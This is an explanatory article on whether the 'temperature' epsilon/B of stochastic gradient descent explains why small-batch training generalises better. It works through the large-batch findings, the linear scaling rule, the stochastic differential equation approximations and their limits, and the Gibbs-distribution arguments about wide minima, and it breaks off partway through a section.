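# Does the temperature of a stochastic differential equation explain why small-batch SGD generalises?

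## Small batches, noise and the claim about temperature

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method for training neural networks, adjusts a network's weights in many small steps, each based on a random sample, or batch, of the training data. Small batches make the direction of each step noisier than large ones do, yet networks trained on small batches often do better on new data. In one popular explanation, borrowed from physics, the randomness of the sampling acts like heat, and its strength is a temperature that determines how well the trained network handles new data. In 2021, researchers at DeepMind and Google and researchers at Princeton reached opposite conclusions about this idea.

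### Loss, gradients and curvature

A loss function turns a network's mistakes into a number. Write $L_j(\omega)$ for the loss on training example $j$ when the weights are $\omega$. With $N$ training examples, the full-batch loss is the average

$$C(\omega)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}L_j(\omega).$$

The gradient $\nabla C(\omega)$ points in the direction in which this loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. An exact gradient costs a pass through all $N$ examples. SGD takes a cheaper estimate from a minibatch, a random subset of $B$ examples:

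$$\omega_{i+1}=\omega_i-\frac{\epsilon}{B}\sum_{j\in\text{batch}}\nabla L_j(\omega_i).$$

The learning rate $\epsilon$ scales the length of each step. An epoch is one pass through the training set, or $N/B$ steps. When $B=N$, the sampling error vanishes and the method becomes full-batch gradient descent.

A low training loss matters only as a means to generalisation, which *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) defines as accurate prediction on new data from the same distribution. For a classifier, the usual measure is test accuracy, the share of held-out examples it labels correctly. Here, "generalisation benefit" means the higher test accuracy of small-batch or large-learning-rate training compared with very large-batch or small-learning-rate training. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017)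 uses "generalization gap" for the difference in test accuracy between batch sizes, but many other papers use it for the difference between training and test accuracy, which is not what "generalisation benefit" means here.

The curvature of the loss is the rate at which its slope changes as the weights move. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along its principal directions. For a loss with a single weight, $C=\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\omega^2$, the curvature is $\lambda$, and a full-batch step with learning rate $\epsilon$ multiplies $\omega$ by $1-\epsilon\lambda$. With $\lambda=10$, a learning rate of 0.15 multiplies $\omega$ by −0.5, so the weight overshoots the minimum but gets closer to it with each step. A learning rate of 0.25 multiplies it by −1.5, so the weight moves further away with each step. The learning rate therefore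 has an upper limit of $2/\lambda$, which comes from curvature rather than noise, and in a network with many weights the largest eigenvalue sets this limit.

A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly around it and sharp if the loss rises steeply in at least some directions. The usual intuition is that the loss on new data is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, and that this shift raises the loss much less at a flat minimum than at a sharp one. However, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) points out that in networks with common activation functions such as ReLU, rescaling the weights can change the curvature arbitrarily without changing the function the network computes. Raw curvature alone therefore cannot show how well a network generalises.

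### The large-batch finding of 2016

Engineers like large batches because many processors can share the work of a single step. By the mid-2010s practitioners had noticed that networks trained this way tended to be worse. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) measured the effect in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks on standard image and speech datasets, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of 10% of the training set. They ran each configuration from five random starting points, with no time limit, until the loss stopped improving.

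| Network and dataset | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (digits) | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 (images) | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
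| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 (images) | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

Large-batch training gave lower test accuracy than small-batch training on all six networks, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. Poor fitting does not seem to be the reason, because average training accuracy was above 98% in every case, and on three of the six networks the large batch fitted the training data slightly better. Ordinary overtraining, in which test accuracy peaks and then falls, was not the reason either, because the test curves had no such peak.

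The sharpness columns give the largest rise in training loss that the researchers found inside a small box around the solution, as a percentage of one plus the loss at the solution. Keskar and colleagues concluded that large-batch training tends to end in sharp minima. They proposed that the noise, or error, in a small-batch gradient pushes the weights out of a sharp basin, while the smaller error in a large-batch gradient is too weak to do so. Sharpness correlated strongly with poor test accuracy, but the experiment did not vary sharpness on its own.

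Later authors usually quote the finding in a simpler form. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, restate it as the claim that, at an unchanged learning rate, a larger batch often means lower test accuracy, even if training continues until the loss stops improving. (The main runs of 2016 used Adam, a relative of SGD that adapts the step for each weight, though large-batch runs with plain SGD gave similar results.) In this form, the finding does not separate the effect of batch size from the effect of $\epsilon/B$. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so moving from 256 examples to 10% of the data multiplies $B$ by about 20 and, at a fixed learning rate, divides $\epsilon/B$ by about 20.

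### Equal epochs, equal steps or unlimited time

A second difficulty is what counts as a fair race. A run on CIFAR-10 that lasts 200 epochs takes about 9,765 steps with batches of 1,024, and only about 610 steps with batches of 16,384. Smith and colleagues distinguish three compute budgets:

- Under a constant epoch budget every run sees the same number of examples, so a larger batch takes fewer steps.
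- Under a constant step budget every run takes the same number of steps, so a larger batch sees more examples. In the case above, 9,765 steps with batches of 16,384 amount to some 3,200 epochs.
- Under an unlimited budget each run continues for as long as it needs to reach its best test accuracy or some preset target.

Comparing batch sizes at equal epochs cannot show whether noise helps generalisation. A run with a very large batch takes few steps in that time and does worse on the training set too, so its poor test accuracy may only reflect unfinished optimisation. Comparing at equal steps gives the large-batch run more updates in which to lower its training loss. If it reaches a lower training loss than the small-batch run and still does worse on the test set, slow optimisation is no longer a good explanation.

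Much of the early criticism of the 2016 finding concerned the number of weight updates. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), Hoffer and colleagues' *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) traced the gap to the small number of updates rather than to the batch size, and found that enough updates could remove it completely. Keskar's runs had no time limit, which weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it. A training loss can level off while the weights still move, so two runs that both stop at that point may have had very different numbers of updates. Shallue and colleagues added in 2018 that many comparisons were made without tuning the learning rate separately for large batches.

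Smith and colleagues trained for the same number of steps at every batch size and searched for the best learning rate at each. Very large batches still did worse on the test set than smaller ones in some models. So there is a gap to explain, but it is smaller and begins at larger batches than a comparison at one fixed learning rate suggests.

### The linear scaling rule

The usual way to adjust SGD's learning rate for a new batch size is the linear scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate by $k$ when the batch size grows by a factor of $k$. For example, a run with $B=256$ and $\epsilon=0.1$ becomes a run with $B=8192$ and $\epsilon=3.2$. Both values grow 32-fold, so $\epsilon/B$ stays at about 0.00039.

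Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, made the rule famous. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the large ImageNet dataset and raised the batch from 256 to 8,192 images without losing accuracy. Training time fell from 29 hours on 8 processors to one hour on 256. Their informal argument compares $k$ small steps with one large step on the same data. Let $g_1,\dots,g_k$ be the average gradients of $k$ successive minibatches. If the weights move so little over these steps that the gradients hardly change, then

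$$\underbrace{\epsilon\,(g_1+\dots+g_k)}_{k\text{ small steps}}\;\approx\;\underbrace{k\epsilon\cdot\tfrac{1}{k}(g_1+\dots+g_k)}_{\text{one large step}}.$$

The two sides match only if the large step uses a learning rate of $k\epsilon$. The assumption fails early in training, when the network changes fast, and Goyal and colleagues handled that phase by starting with a low learning rate and raising it gradually. It also fails when $k$ is too large; on ImageNet, accuracy dropped quickly when batches exceeded about 8,000 images. The rule is specific to SGD. For Adam, *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) reports that a square-root rule, which multiplies the learning rate by $\sqrt{k}$, matches small-batch training more closely.

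Together with the 2016 finding, the rule suggests, but doesn't establish, that the ratio $\epsilon/B$ is what matters. Increasing the batch size at a fixed learning rate lowers $\epsilon/B$ and often hurts, while increasing it at a fixed $\epsilon/B$ does no harm over a wide range. The argument above is only that two procedures follow nearly the same path. It doesn't rely on noise being useful, and it gives no reason why that path leads to a good network. Goyal and colleagues concluded that the trouble with large batches, at least on ImageNet, was difficult optimisation rather than poor generalisation.

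### Why the ratio has the name temperature

Brownian motion is the jitter of a pollen grain in water as molecules hit it. In the mathematical version, the particle receives an independent random kick in each short interval of time, with variance proportional to the length of the interval. If the particle also slides downhill on a hilly surface, its motion is called Langevin diffusion. In the strict sense, the kicks are equally strong in every direction and at every point, as they would be in a fluid of uniform temperature. The particle stays in one valley for a long time when the fluid is cold, but crosses ridges and visits much more of the surface as the temperature rises.

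SGD looks similar. A minibatch gradient is the full-batch gradient plus a sampling error, so each step combines a slide with a kick. A larger batch averages more of the error away, and a larger learning rate magnifies what remains, with the result that the overall strength of the noise goes as

$$T=\frac{\epsilon}{B}.$$

This ratio is the temperature. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) describe SGD at a constant learning rate as moving towards an optimum and then bouncing around near it, much as Langevin-type algorithms do. They wanted to use the bouncing as a statistical sampler that needs little computation, not to explain test accuracy. *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (2026) still calls the ratio a temperature parameter. The analogy is loose in one important respect, because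 the noise in SGD comes from differences between training examples and is far from equal in all directions.

The temperature of SGD acts during training and affects which weights the model ends up with. It is unrelated to the "temperature" setting of a chatbot, which controls how randomly a finished model picks its next word.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the claim is that temperature alone determines the generalisation benefit. Two runs with the same network, data, number of epochs and $\epsilon/B$ should reach the same test accuracy, whatever the separate values of $\epsilon$ and $B$. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017) come close to this in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* when they call the ratio, rather than the batch size alone, the "critical control parameter" (although the third factor in their title is the covariance of the gradients, which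 the ratio leaves out). Park, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2019) put it more strongly in *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization*, where they cite Smith and Le and write that at sufficiently small learning rates the dynamics of SGD are "controlled solely by the noise scale". The noise scale is $\epsilon N/B$, which is proportional to $T$ for a given training set. Each task would then have a best noise scale, and any learning rate and batch size that give that noise scale would do equally well after long enough training.

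The weak form of the claim is only that minibatch noise helps and that $T$ summarises the amount of noise well. Under this form, other factors could also matter, such as the direction of the noise, the length of the steps and the stage of training at which the noise acts.

An experiment can separate the two forms by holding $T$ fixed and changing something else. If test accuracy changes, the strong form is wrong, at least in that setting, but the weak form may still be true. The weak form is in doubt only if training can work just as well without minibatch noise.

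The strong form also requires a small learning rate, yet deep networks often do best on the test set when the learning rate is moderately large. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) built a rival explanation on that fact in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They attribute the benefit to bias from steps of finite size. A finite step departs systematically from the smooth downhill path. This bias does not average out over random minibatches, and it can steer training towards weights that generalise better.

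For small batches, the strength of this bias is also proportional to $\epsilon/B$, so the success of the linear scaling rule is not evidence for one answer over the other. The 2021 paper uses its own experiments to "challenge the prevailing view" that the benefit comes from temperature. Its first author, Samuel Smith, had helped to establish that view as a co-author of the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers, which argued that there is a best noise scale or temperature.

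## From minibatch updates to a stochastic differential equation

The strong claim rests on a short derivation that turns the SGD update into a differential equation in which $\epsilon$ and $B$ appear only as the ratio $\epsilon/B$. Most of the later disagreement is about how far one can trust that equation at the learning rates people use.

### The error in a minibatch gradient

Write $\xi$ for the sampling error in a minibatch gradient:

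$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j\in\text{batch}}\nabla L_j(\omega)=\nabla C(\omega)+\xi .$$

Every example has the same chance of entering the batch, so $\xi$ averages to zero over all possible batches. Its typical size depends on how much the gradients of single examples differ, which the gradient covariance measures:

$$\Sigma(\omega)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(\nabla L_j-\nabla C\big)\big(\nabla L_j-\nabla C\big)^{\top}.$$

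For a network with $d$ weights this is a $d\times d$ matrix. Each diagonal entry is the variance of one weight's gradient across the training set, and the other entries record which weights' gradients vary together. For a batch of $B$ different examples, chosen at random,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\xi)=\Big(\frac{1}{B}-\frac{1}{N}\Big)\Sigma(\omega).$$

The $1/B$ term comes from averaging, so four times as many examples halve the typical error. The $1/N$ term corrects for drawing from a finite dataset without repeats. On CIFAR-10 the correction lowers the variance by only 0.26% at $B=128$, so the derivation drops it and uses $\Sigma/B$.

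### From a random step to a differential equation

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent random terms with finite variance is approximately Gaussian. A minibatch gradient is such an average, so the SGD update becomes

$$\omega_{i+1}=\omega_i-\epsilon\nabla C(\omega_i)+\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{B}}\,\Sigma(\omega_i)^{1/2}z_i ,$$

where $z_i$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and the matrix square root $\Sigma^{1/2}$ gives the kicks the right covariance.

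A stochastic differential equation (SDE) describes motion in continuous time as the sum of a steady part, the drift, and a random part driven by Brownian motion $W_t$. The SDE model of SGD is

$$d\omega=-\nabla C(\omega)\,dt+\sqrt{T}\,\Sigma(\omega)^{1/2}\,dW_t ,\qquad T=\frac{\epsilon}{B}.$$

The simplest way to solve such an equation on a computer is the Euler–Maruyama method. It advances time in short steps $\Delta t$, holds the drift and the noise matrix fixed during each step, and adds a Gaussian kick with variance proportional to $\Delta t$:

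$$\omega_{i+1}=\omega_i-\Delta t\,\nabla C(\omega_i)+\sqrt{T\,\Delta t}\;\Sigma(\omega_i)^{1/2}z_i .$$

If $\Delta t=\epsilon$, then $\sqrt{T\epsilon}=\epsilon/\sqrt{B}$, and the discretised SDE is exactly the SGD update above. SGD with Gaussian errors is therefore a rough numerical solution of the SDE. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that all runs with the same $\epsilon/B$ discretise the same equation, and that $\epsilon$ by itself only determines how coarse the discretisation is.

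The table gives the corresponding numbers for a training run on CIFAR-10. Its last two rows give the variance of the kicks as a multiple of $\Sigma$, and the last row assumes that $\Sigma$ stays roughly constant over the epoch.

| | $\epsilon=0.1$, $B=128$ | $\epsilon=0.2$, $B=256$ | $\epsilon=0.1$, $B=256$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature $T$ | 0.00078 | 0.00078 | 0.00039 |
| Steps per epoch | 390.6 | 195.3 | 195.3 |
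| SDE time per epoch | 39.1 | 39.1 | 19.5 |
| Variance per step | 0.000078 | 0.000156 | 0.000039 |
| Variance per epoch | 0.0305 | 0.0305 | 0.0076 |

Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size halves the number of steps per epoch but doubles the SDE time that each step covers, so an epoch covers the same SDE time with the same total noise. Doubling only the batch size halves both the temperature and the SDE time per epoch.

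### Other definitions of the temperature

Several quantities go by the name of temperature or noise scale. Smith and Le work with the sum of the losses over the training set instead of the average. Their gradient is $N$ times larger and their time step is $\epsilon/N$, which gives a noise scale of

$$g=\epsilon\Big(\frac{N}{B}-1\Big)=T(N-B)\approx NT .$$

With a fixed training set, holding $g$ constant is nearly the same as holding $T$ constant. But if the training set doubles, holding $g$ constant means halving $T$, so the two conventions imply different ways to rescale a run when new data arrive.

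Other definitions of temperature also depend on the variance of the gradients. When $\Sigma=\sigma^2 I$, so that the noise is equally strong in all directions, Jastrzębski and colleagues define the temperature as $\epsilon\sigma^2/B$. This is closer to physics because it measures the actual strength of the kicks, but it can't be calculated from the training settings alone, since $\sigma^2$ depends on the network and the data. Definitions also differ by a factor of two. Physicists write the covariance of the kicks in a Langevin diffusion as twice the temperature. In *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?*, Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo (2025) follow this convention and use $\epsilon/2B$, which they call the effective learning rate.

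| Convention | Formula | In terms of $T$ | Value at $\epsilon=0.1$, $B=128$, $N=50{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature $T$ | $\epsilon/B$ | $T$ | 0.00078 |
| Smith and Le | $\epsilon(N/B-1)$ | about $NT$ | 38.96 |
| Jastrzębski and colleagues | $\epsilon\sigma^2/B$ | $\sigma^2T$ | depends on $\sigma^2$ |
| Barbieri and colleagues | $\epsilon/2B$ | $T/2$ | 0.00039 |

Much practical training also uses momentum, in which each update carries over a fraction $m$ of the previous one, often 0.9. A single gradient then moves the weights by $\epsilon$ at once, by $\epsilon m$ at the next step, by $\epsilon m^2$ at the one after, and so on, for a total of $\epsilon/(1-m)$. The temperature becomes

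$$T_m=\frac{1}{B}\cdot\frac{\epsilon}{1-m},$$

which is ten times $\epsilon/B$ at $m=0.9$. Smith and Le obtained the same factor from a Langevin equation with friction. The full description has more to it, though. Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, derived a pair of equations, one for the weights and one for their velocity. The single number $T_m$ can replace that pair only over stretches much longer than the memory of the velocity, about $1/(1-m)$ steps.

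### What the derivation assumes

The derivation treats the batches as independent random draws. Most training code instead shuffles the data once per epoch, so each example appears exactly once. If the weights hardly moved during the epoch, the errors of its batches would then add up to zero, whereas independent draws would leave the variance in the first table. In practice this seems to matter less than one might expect. In *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* (2021), Li, Malladi and Arora compared SGD with SVAG, an algorithm that approximates the SDE, and found a negligible difference in performance with shuffling and with random draws, both with and without replacement. Their theorem covers only independent draws, so the support for shuffling is purely experimental.

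The central limit theorem needs light tails, meaning that extreme gradients are rare enough for batch averages to approach a Gaussian quickly. Smith and Le checked this for one weight in the output layer of a small, untrained network. Across single examples, the weight's gradient had a clearly non-Gaussian distribution with two peaks, but averaging over batches of 30 gave a single, slightly skewed peak. This is reassuring but limited evidence, and researchers later disputed whether gradient noise in trained networks has heavy tails.

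Dropping the $1/N$ is accurate only when $N$ is much larger than $B$. When the batch is 10% of the data, as in the large-batch runs of Keskar and colleagues, the true variance is 10% below $\Sigma/B$, which is a modest error. When the batch is half the data, the true variance is 50% below. At $B=N$ the noise is zero, but the formula $\epsilon/B$ still gives a positive temperature.

The most fragile assumption is that the step is small. Euler's method is accurate only if the gradient hardly changes during a step, so $\epsilon$ times the curvature must be well below 1. In the earlier one-weight example, with $\lambda=10$ and $\epsilon=0.15$, a step of gradient descent multiplies the weight by $-0.5$, which takes it past the minimum. Over the same time, the drift of the SDE multiplies the weight by $e^{-1.5}\approx0.22$, so it approaches the minimum without crossing it. At $\epsilon=0.01$ the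 two factors are 0.900 and 0.905.

The noise is off as well. If the gradient error has constant variance $\sigma^2/B$, the long-run variance of the weight around the minimum is

$$\underbrace{\frac{T\sigma^2}{2\lambda}}_{\text{SDE}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{T\sigma^2}{2\lambda}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\epsilon\lambda/2}}_{\text{SGD}} .$$

The extra factor is about 1.05 at $\epsilon=0.01$ but 4 at $\epsilon=0.15$. So even in a bowl with one weight, two runs at the same temperature can spread out very differently if one takes large steps.

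### What "weak approximation" proves

Li, Tai and E (2015), in *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms*, put the model on a firmer footing. SGD draws its randomness from the batches and the SDE draws it from an unrelated Brownian motion, so it makes no sense to ask for matching paths. The proof compares averages over many runs instead. Let $h$ be a smooth function of the weights that grows no faster than a polynomial, such as the square of one weight. The SDE is a weak approximation of order $\alpha$ up to time $\tau$ if, for every such $h$,

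$$\max_{i\le \tau/\epsilon}\big|\,\mathbb{E}\,h(\omega_i)-\mathbb{E}\,h(\omega(i\epsilon))\,\big|\le K\epsilon^{\alpha}.$$

Here $\omega_i$ are the SGD weights after $i$ steps, $\omega(i\epsilon)$ are the SDE weights at the corresponding time, and $K$ is a constant independent of $\epsilon$. The SDE model has order 1, so halving the learning rate halves the bound.

The proof compares SGD with the SDE over a single step, where the mean and covariance of their displacements agree up to terms of size $\epsilon^2$. Reaching time $\tau$ takes $\tau/\epsilon$ steps, so the accumulated error is at most a constant multiple of $\epsilon$. The batch errors need not be Gaussian, even for batches of one example, because many small errors add up to a nearly Gaussian displacement.

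How much this guarantees for a real network depends on $K$. Li, Tai and E note that $K$ depends on the time horizon, the number of weights and the smoothness of the loss, but they do not estimate it tightly. According to Li, Malladi and Arora, the learning rate may in the worst case have to be exponentially small in the training time. Li and Wang (2022), in *On uniform-in-time diffusion approximation for stochastic gradient descent*, proved a bound that holds for all times, but only for a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a single bowl. For general losses, their result holds up to a time of order $\log(1/\epsilon)$. At $\epsilon=0.1$ that logarithm is 2.3, while one epoch in the example above takes 39 units of time. Because the constants are unknown, this comparison only suggests that the result may not cover a full epoch.

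The theorems also do not directly cover test accuracy, which limits what they can show about generalisation. Test accuracy jumps whenever a prediction flips, so it is not a smooth function of the weights.

### The vanishing temperature

The theorems let $\epsilon$ go to zero while $B$ stays fixed, so $T=\epsilon/B$ goes to zero too. One unit of SDE time takes $1/\epsilon$ steps, each of which adds a variance of $\epsilon^2\Sigma/B$, for a total of $T\Sigma$. In the limit the noise vanishes and only gradient flow remains, the smooth downhill path $d\omega/dt=-\nabla C(\omega)$. *Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Continuous Time* (2020) proves the same limit for a continuous-time version of SGD that switches between parts of the data at random moments.

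Yaida (2018), in *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent*, objects that there is "no limit in which SGD asymptotically reduces to" the SDE. The variance of Brownian noise is proportional to the time step, while the variance of the noise in SGD's updates is proportional to the square of the time step. Keeping $T$ fixed as $\epsilon$ shrinks would therefore require shrinking the batch as well. At the temperature of the worked example, the batch reaches a single image when $\epsilon=0.00078$, and any smaller learning rate would require a fraction of an image. The usual derivation avoids this by holding the $\epsilon$ inside $T$ fixed while sending the time step, which is also $\epsilon$, to zero. Yaida calls that inconsistent, but accepts the SDE as a reasonable approximation when $\epsilon$ times the Hessian is small and the noise is close to Gaussian.

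*On the diffusion approximation of nonconvex stochastic gradient descent* (2017) points out that the weak error in the order-1 theorem is still of order $\epsilon$ if the noise is deleted from the SDE. Li and Wang add that any smooth, positive definite noise matrix would also keep the error at that order. Because the theorem holds equally well without noise, it cannot be evidence that noise of strength $T$ explains anything. The noise term is still useful for describing how far individual runs scatter around the average path, a distance of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

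Li, Malladi and Arora argue that wherever the learning rate is small enough for the proofs, SGD and full-batch gradient descent should perform alike, since both follow gradient flow. The two methods performed differently in their CIFAR-10 training run, which suggests that practical learning rates are too large for the proofs to apply. At those rates the SDE model is a heuristic, so the case for it has to come from experiments.

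### The second-order equation

One remedy is to correct the drift for the length of the step. On the way down a bowl the gradient keeps shrinking, but a discrete step uses its initial value all the way and so goes further than gradient flow would in the same time. To keep up with SGD, a smooth path needs a slightly steeper surface. Suppose the drift is $-\nabla C+\epsilon b$, with $b$ still unknown. Without noise, following it for a time $\epsilon$ gives a displacement of

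$$-\epsilon\nabla C+\epsilon^2\Big(\tfrac12\,\nabla^2C\,\nabla C+b\Big)+\text{terms of order }\epsilon^3 ,$$

where $\nabla^2C$ is the Hessian. A gradient descent step is $-\epsilon\nabla C$ and nothing more, so the bracket has to vanish. This gives $b=-\tfrac12\nabla^2C\,\nabla C$, which equals $-\tfrac14\nabla\lVert\nabla C\rVert^2$. The second-order SDE of Li, Tai and E is therefore

$$d\omega=-\nabla\Big(C(\omega)+\frac{\epsilon}{4}\lVert\nabla C(\omega)\rVert^2\Big)dt+\sqrt{T}\,\Sigma(\omega)^{1/2}\,dW_t .$$

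This equation has weak order 2, so halving $\epsilon$ cuts the error bound to a quarter. *A continuous-time analysis of distributed stochastic gradient* (2018) writes the equation with the batch size explicit. In this form, the noise depends on $\epsilon/B$ and the drift correction depends on $\epsilon$ alone. Doubling both $\epsilon$ and $B$ therefore doubles the correction but leaves the noise unchanged, so the strong claim can be exact only to first order in the learning rate. The correction also penalises steep regions of the loss, and the rival explanation of 2021 starts from a similar penalty.

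Higher order does not mean better in every respect. An example from Li, Tai and E has one weight and two training examples, with losses $(\omega-1)^2-1$ and $(\omega+1)^2-1$, whose average is $\omega^2$. For batches of one example and $\epsilon=0.1$, one can work everything out exactly:

| | Factor by which one step shrinks the mean | Long-run variance |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.800 | 0.111 |
| SDE model | 0.819 | 0.100 |
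| Second-order SDE | 0.803 | 0.091 |

The second-order equation gets the mean almost right but underestimates the variance by more than the simple model does. Both errors in the variance are of order $\epsilon^2$, which is consistent with the theorem, but its bound is little help in telling which equation is closer at a given learning rate.

### Equations from 2024 onwards

The problem in the last column comes from the noise term. SGD adds all of a step's noise at the end of the step, whereas the SDE adds it gradually, so the drift damps the earlier noise before the step is over. Li, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Hessian-Aware Stochastic Differential Equation for Modelling SGD*, compensate for this by including the Hessian in the noise term as well as the drift. For the example above, their equation gives exactly 0.800 and 0.111. It reproduces the distribution of SGD on any quadratic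 loss if the Hessian and the noise covariance have the same principal directions, or if the step is small enough.

The difference is largest where SGD is unstable. In simulations with a learning rate of 2.1, SGD escaped from both a minimum and a saddle point (where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others). The simple SDE and the second-order SDE both stayed at the minimum, and the second-order SDE also stayed at the saddle point. It stayed there because its drift along a direction with curvature $-\mu$ is $\mu(1-\epsilon\mu/2)\omega$, which points back towards the saddle once $\epsilon\mu$ exceeds 2. These results matter for any theory in which SGD generalises well because it leaves sharp minima, since the usual SDE can fail to reproduce those escapes.

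On general losses, the Hessian-aware equation requires $\epsilon$ to be below one divided by the largest curvature, which is half the learning rate at which gradient descent becomes unstable. One also cannot keep adding terms until the match is perfect, because beyond second order an SDE would have to meet more conditions than there are functions available to meet them. Measuring the errors directly is laborious too. For a linear model with a single weight, *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) used sample sizes between $10^8$ and $2\cdot10^9$ to make the statistical error negligible.

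For linear regression, Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien (2024), in *Stochastic Differential Equations Models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent*, write out $\Sigma$ explicitly. Each example contributes noise only along its own input vector, in proportion to the model's error on that example. If the model can fit every example perfectly, the noise shrinks to zero as training approaches that fit, even though $\epsilon$ and $B$ never change. In deep networks, the noise is also limited to certain directions. Barbieri and colleagues note that $\Sigma$ has rank at most $N-1$, so a network with ten million weights and 50,000 training images receives noise in at most 49,999 independent directions at any point. $T$ multiplies a matrix that changes throughout training and is zero in most directions, so the amount of noise varies even when $T$ is constant.

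For other optimisers, drift and noise are no longer separate. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues, 2024) derives equations for SignSGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient component, and for AdamW, a common variant of Adam. In its experiments on several small networks, including a transformer, numerical solutions of the equations tracked the optimisers closely. Noise enters only the random term of the SDE for SGD, but in the SDE for SignSGD it also slows the drift when the gradient is weak compared with the noise. The batch size therefore affects the speed of descent as well as the scatter, and the ratio $\epsilon/B$ no longer describes its effect.

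## How temperature could favour solutions that generalise

The SDE model describes how the weights move, but it doesn't explain why a higher temperature should help the network generalise. The usual argument is that stronger noise makes the weights settle in wider minima, and that wider minima generalise better. There is a simple proof of the first claim, but it assumes a kind of noise that SGD does not have.

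### The Gibbs distribution and two minima

Suppose that $\Sigma=\sigma^2I$ everywhere, and write $\tau=T\sigma^2$ for the noise strength (here $\tau$ has nothing to do with the time horizon of the weak-approximation theorem). The SDE model is then a strict Langevin diffusion:

$$d\omega=-\nabla C(\omega)\,dt+\sqrt{\tau}\,dW_t .$$

The gradient carries probability downhill and the noise spreads it out again. In the long run the two flows cancel at every point, so the density $p$ satisfies $p\,\nabla C+\tfrac{\tau}{2}\nabla p=0$. The solution is the Gibbs distribution

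$$p(\omega)\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2\,C(\omega)}{\tau}\Big).$$

Shi, Su and Jordan (2020), in *On Learning Rates and Schrödinger Operators*, prove that this is the only long-run distribution if the loss rises fast enough far from the origin, as it does with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Jastrzębski and colleagues print the exponent as $-C/(2\tau)$, which is too small by a factor of four. For a single bowl, $C=\tfrac12\lambda\omega^2$, the formula above gives a variance of $\tau/(2\lambda)$, matching the SDE's value in the previous section, while the printed exponent gives $2\tau/\lambda$.

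Now take a loss with one weight and two minima. Minimum A has loss 0 and curvature 100, and minimum B has loss 0.05 and curvature 1. The probability of finding the weight near a minimum is roughly the height of the density there times the width of its peak, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. The odds of B to A are therefore

$$\frac{p_B}{p_A}=\sqrt{\frac{100}{1}}\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2\times0.05}{\tau}\Big)=10\,e^{-0.1/\tau}.$$

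| Noise strength $\tau$ | Odds of B to A | Odds with the misprinted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.82 |
| 0.043 | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 7.8 |

As the temperature rises, the diffusion goes from being almost always in the deep, narrow minimum to being more often in the shallow, wide one. Raising $\tau$ from $0.01$ to $0.1$ corresponds to cutting the batch size tenfold at the same learning rate, which is how the argument links small batches to wide minima.

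With many weights, the factor of 10 becomes $\sqrt{\det H_A/\det H_B}$, where $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the Hessians at the two minima. If A has only twice the curvature of B in each of 100 directions, width alone favours B by a factor of $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, and the odds are even at $\tau\approx0.003$ instead of 0.043.

Temperature matters here only because A and B differ in training loss. If they were equally deep, the exponential would equal 1 and the wide minimum would win by the same factor at every low temperature. Large networks can often fit their training data almost perfectly in many ways, so this case is not far-fetched. The Gibbs distribution therefore explains a preference for width more easily than it explains why that preference should depend on $\epsilon/B$. (The formula also needs positive curvature in every direction, whereas large networks usually have many flat directions,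 where the determinant is zero.)

### Loss and width inside one minimum

A second argument does without equal noise. Near the bottom of a bowl with Hessian $H$ and constant gradient covariance $\Sigma$, the weights settle into a Gaussian cloud. Mandt and colleagues give the equation for its covariance $V$:

$$HV+VH=T\,\Sigma .$$

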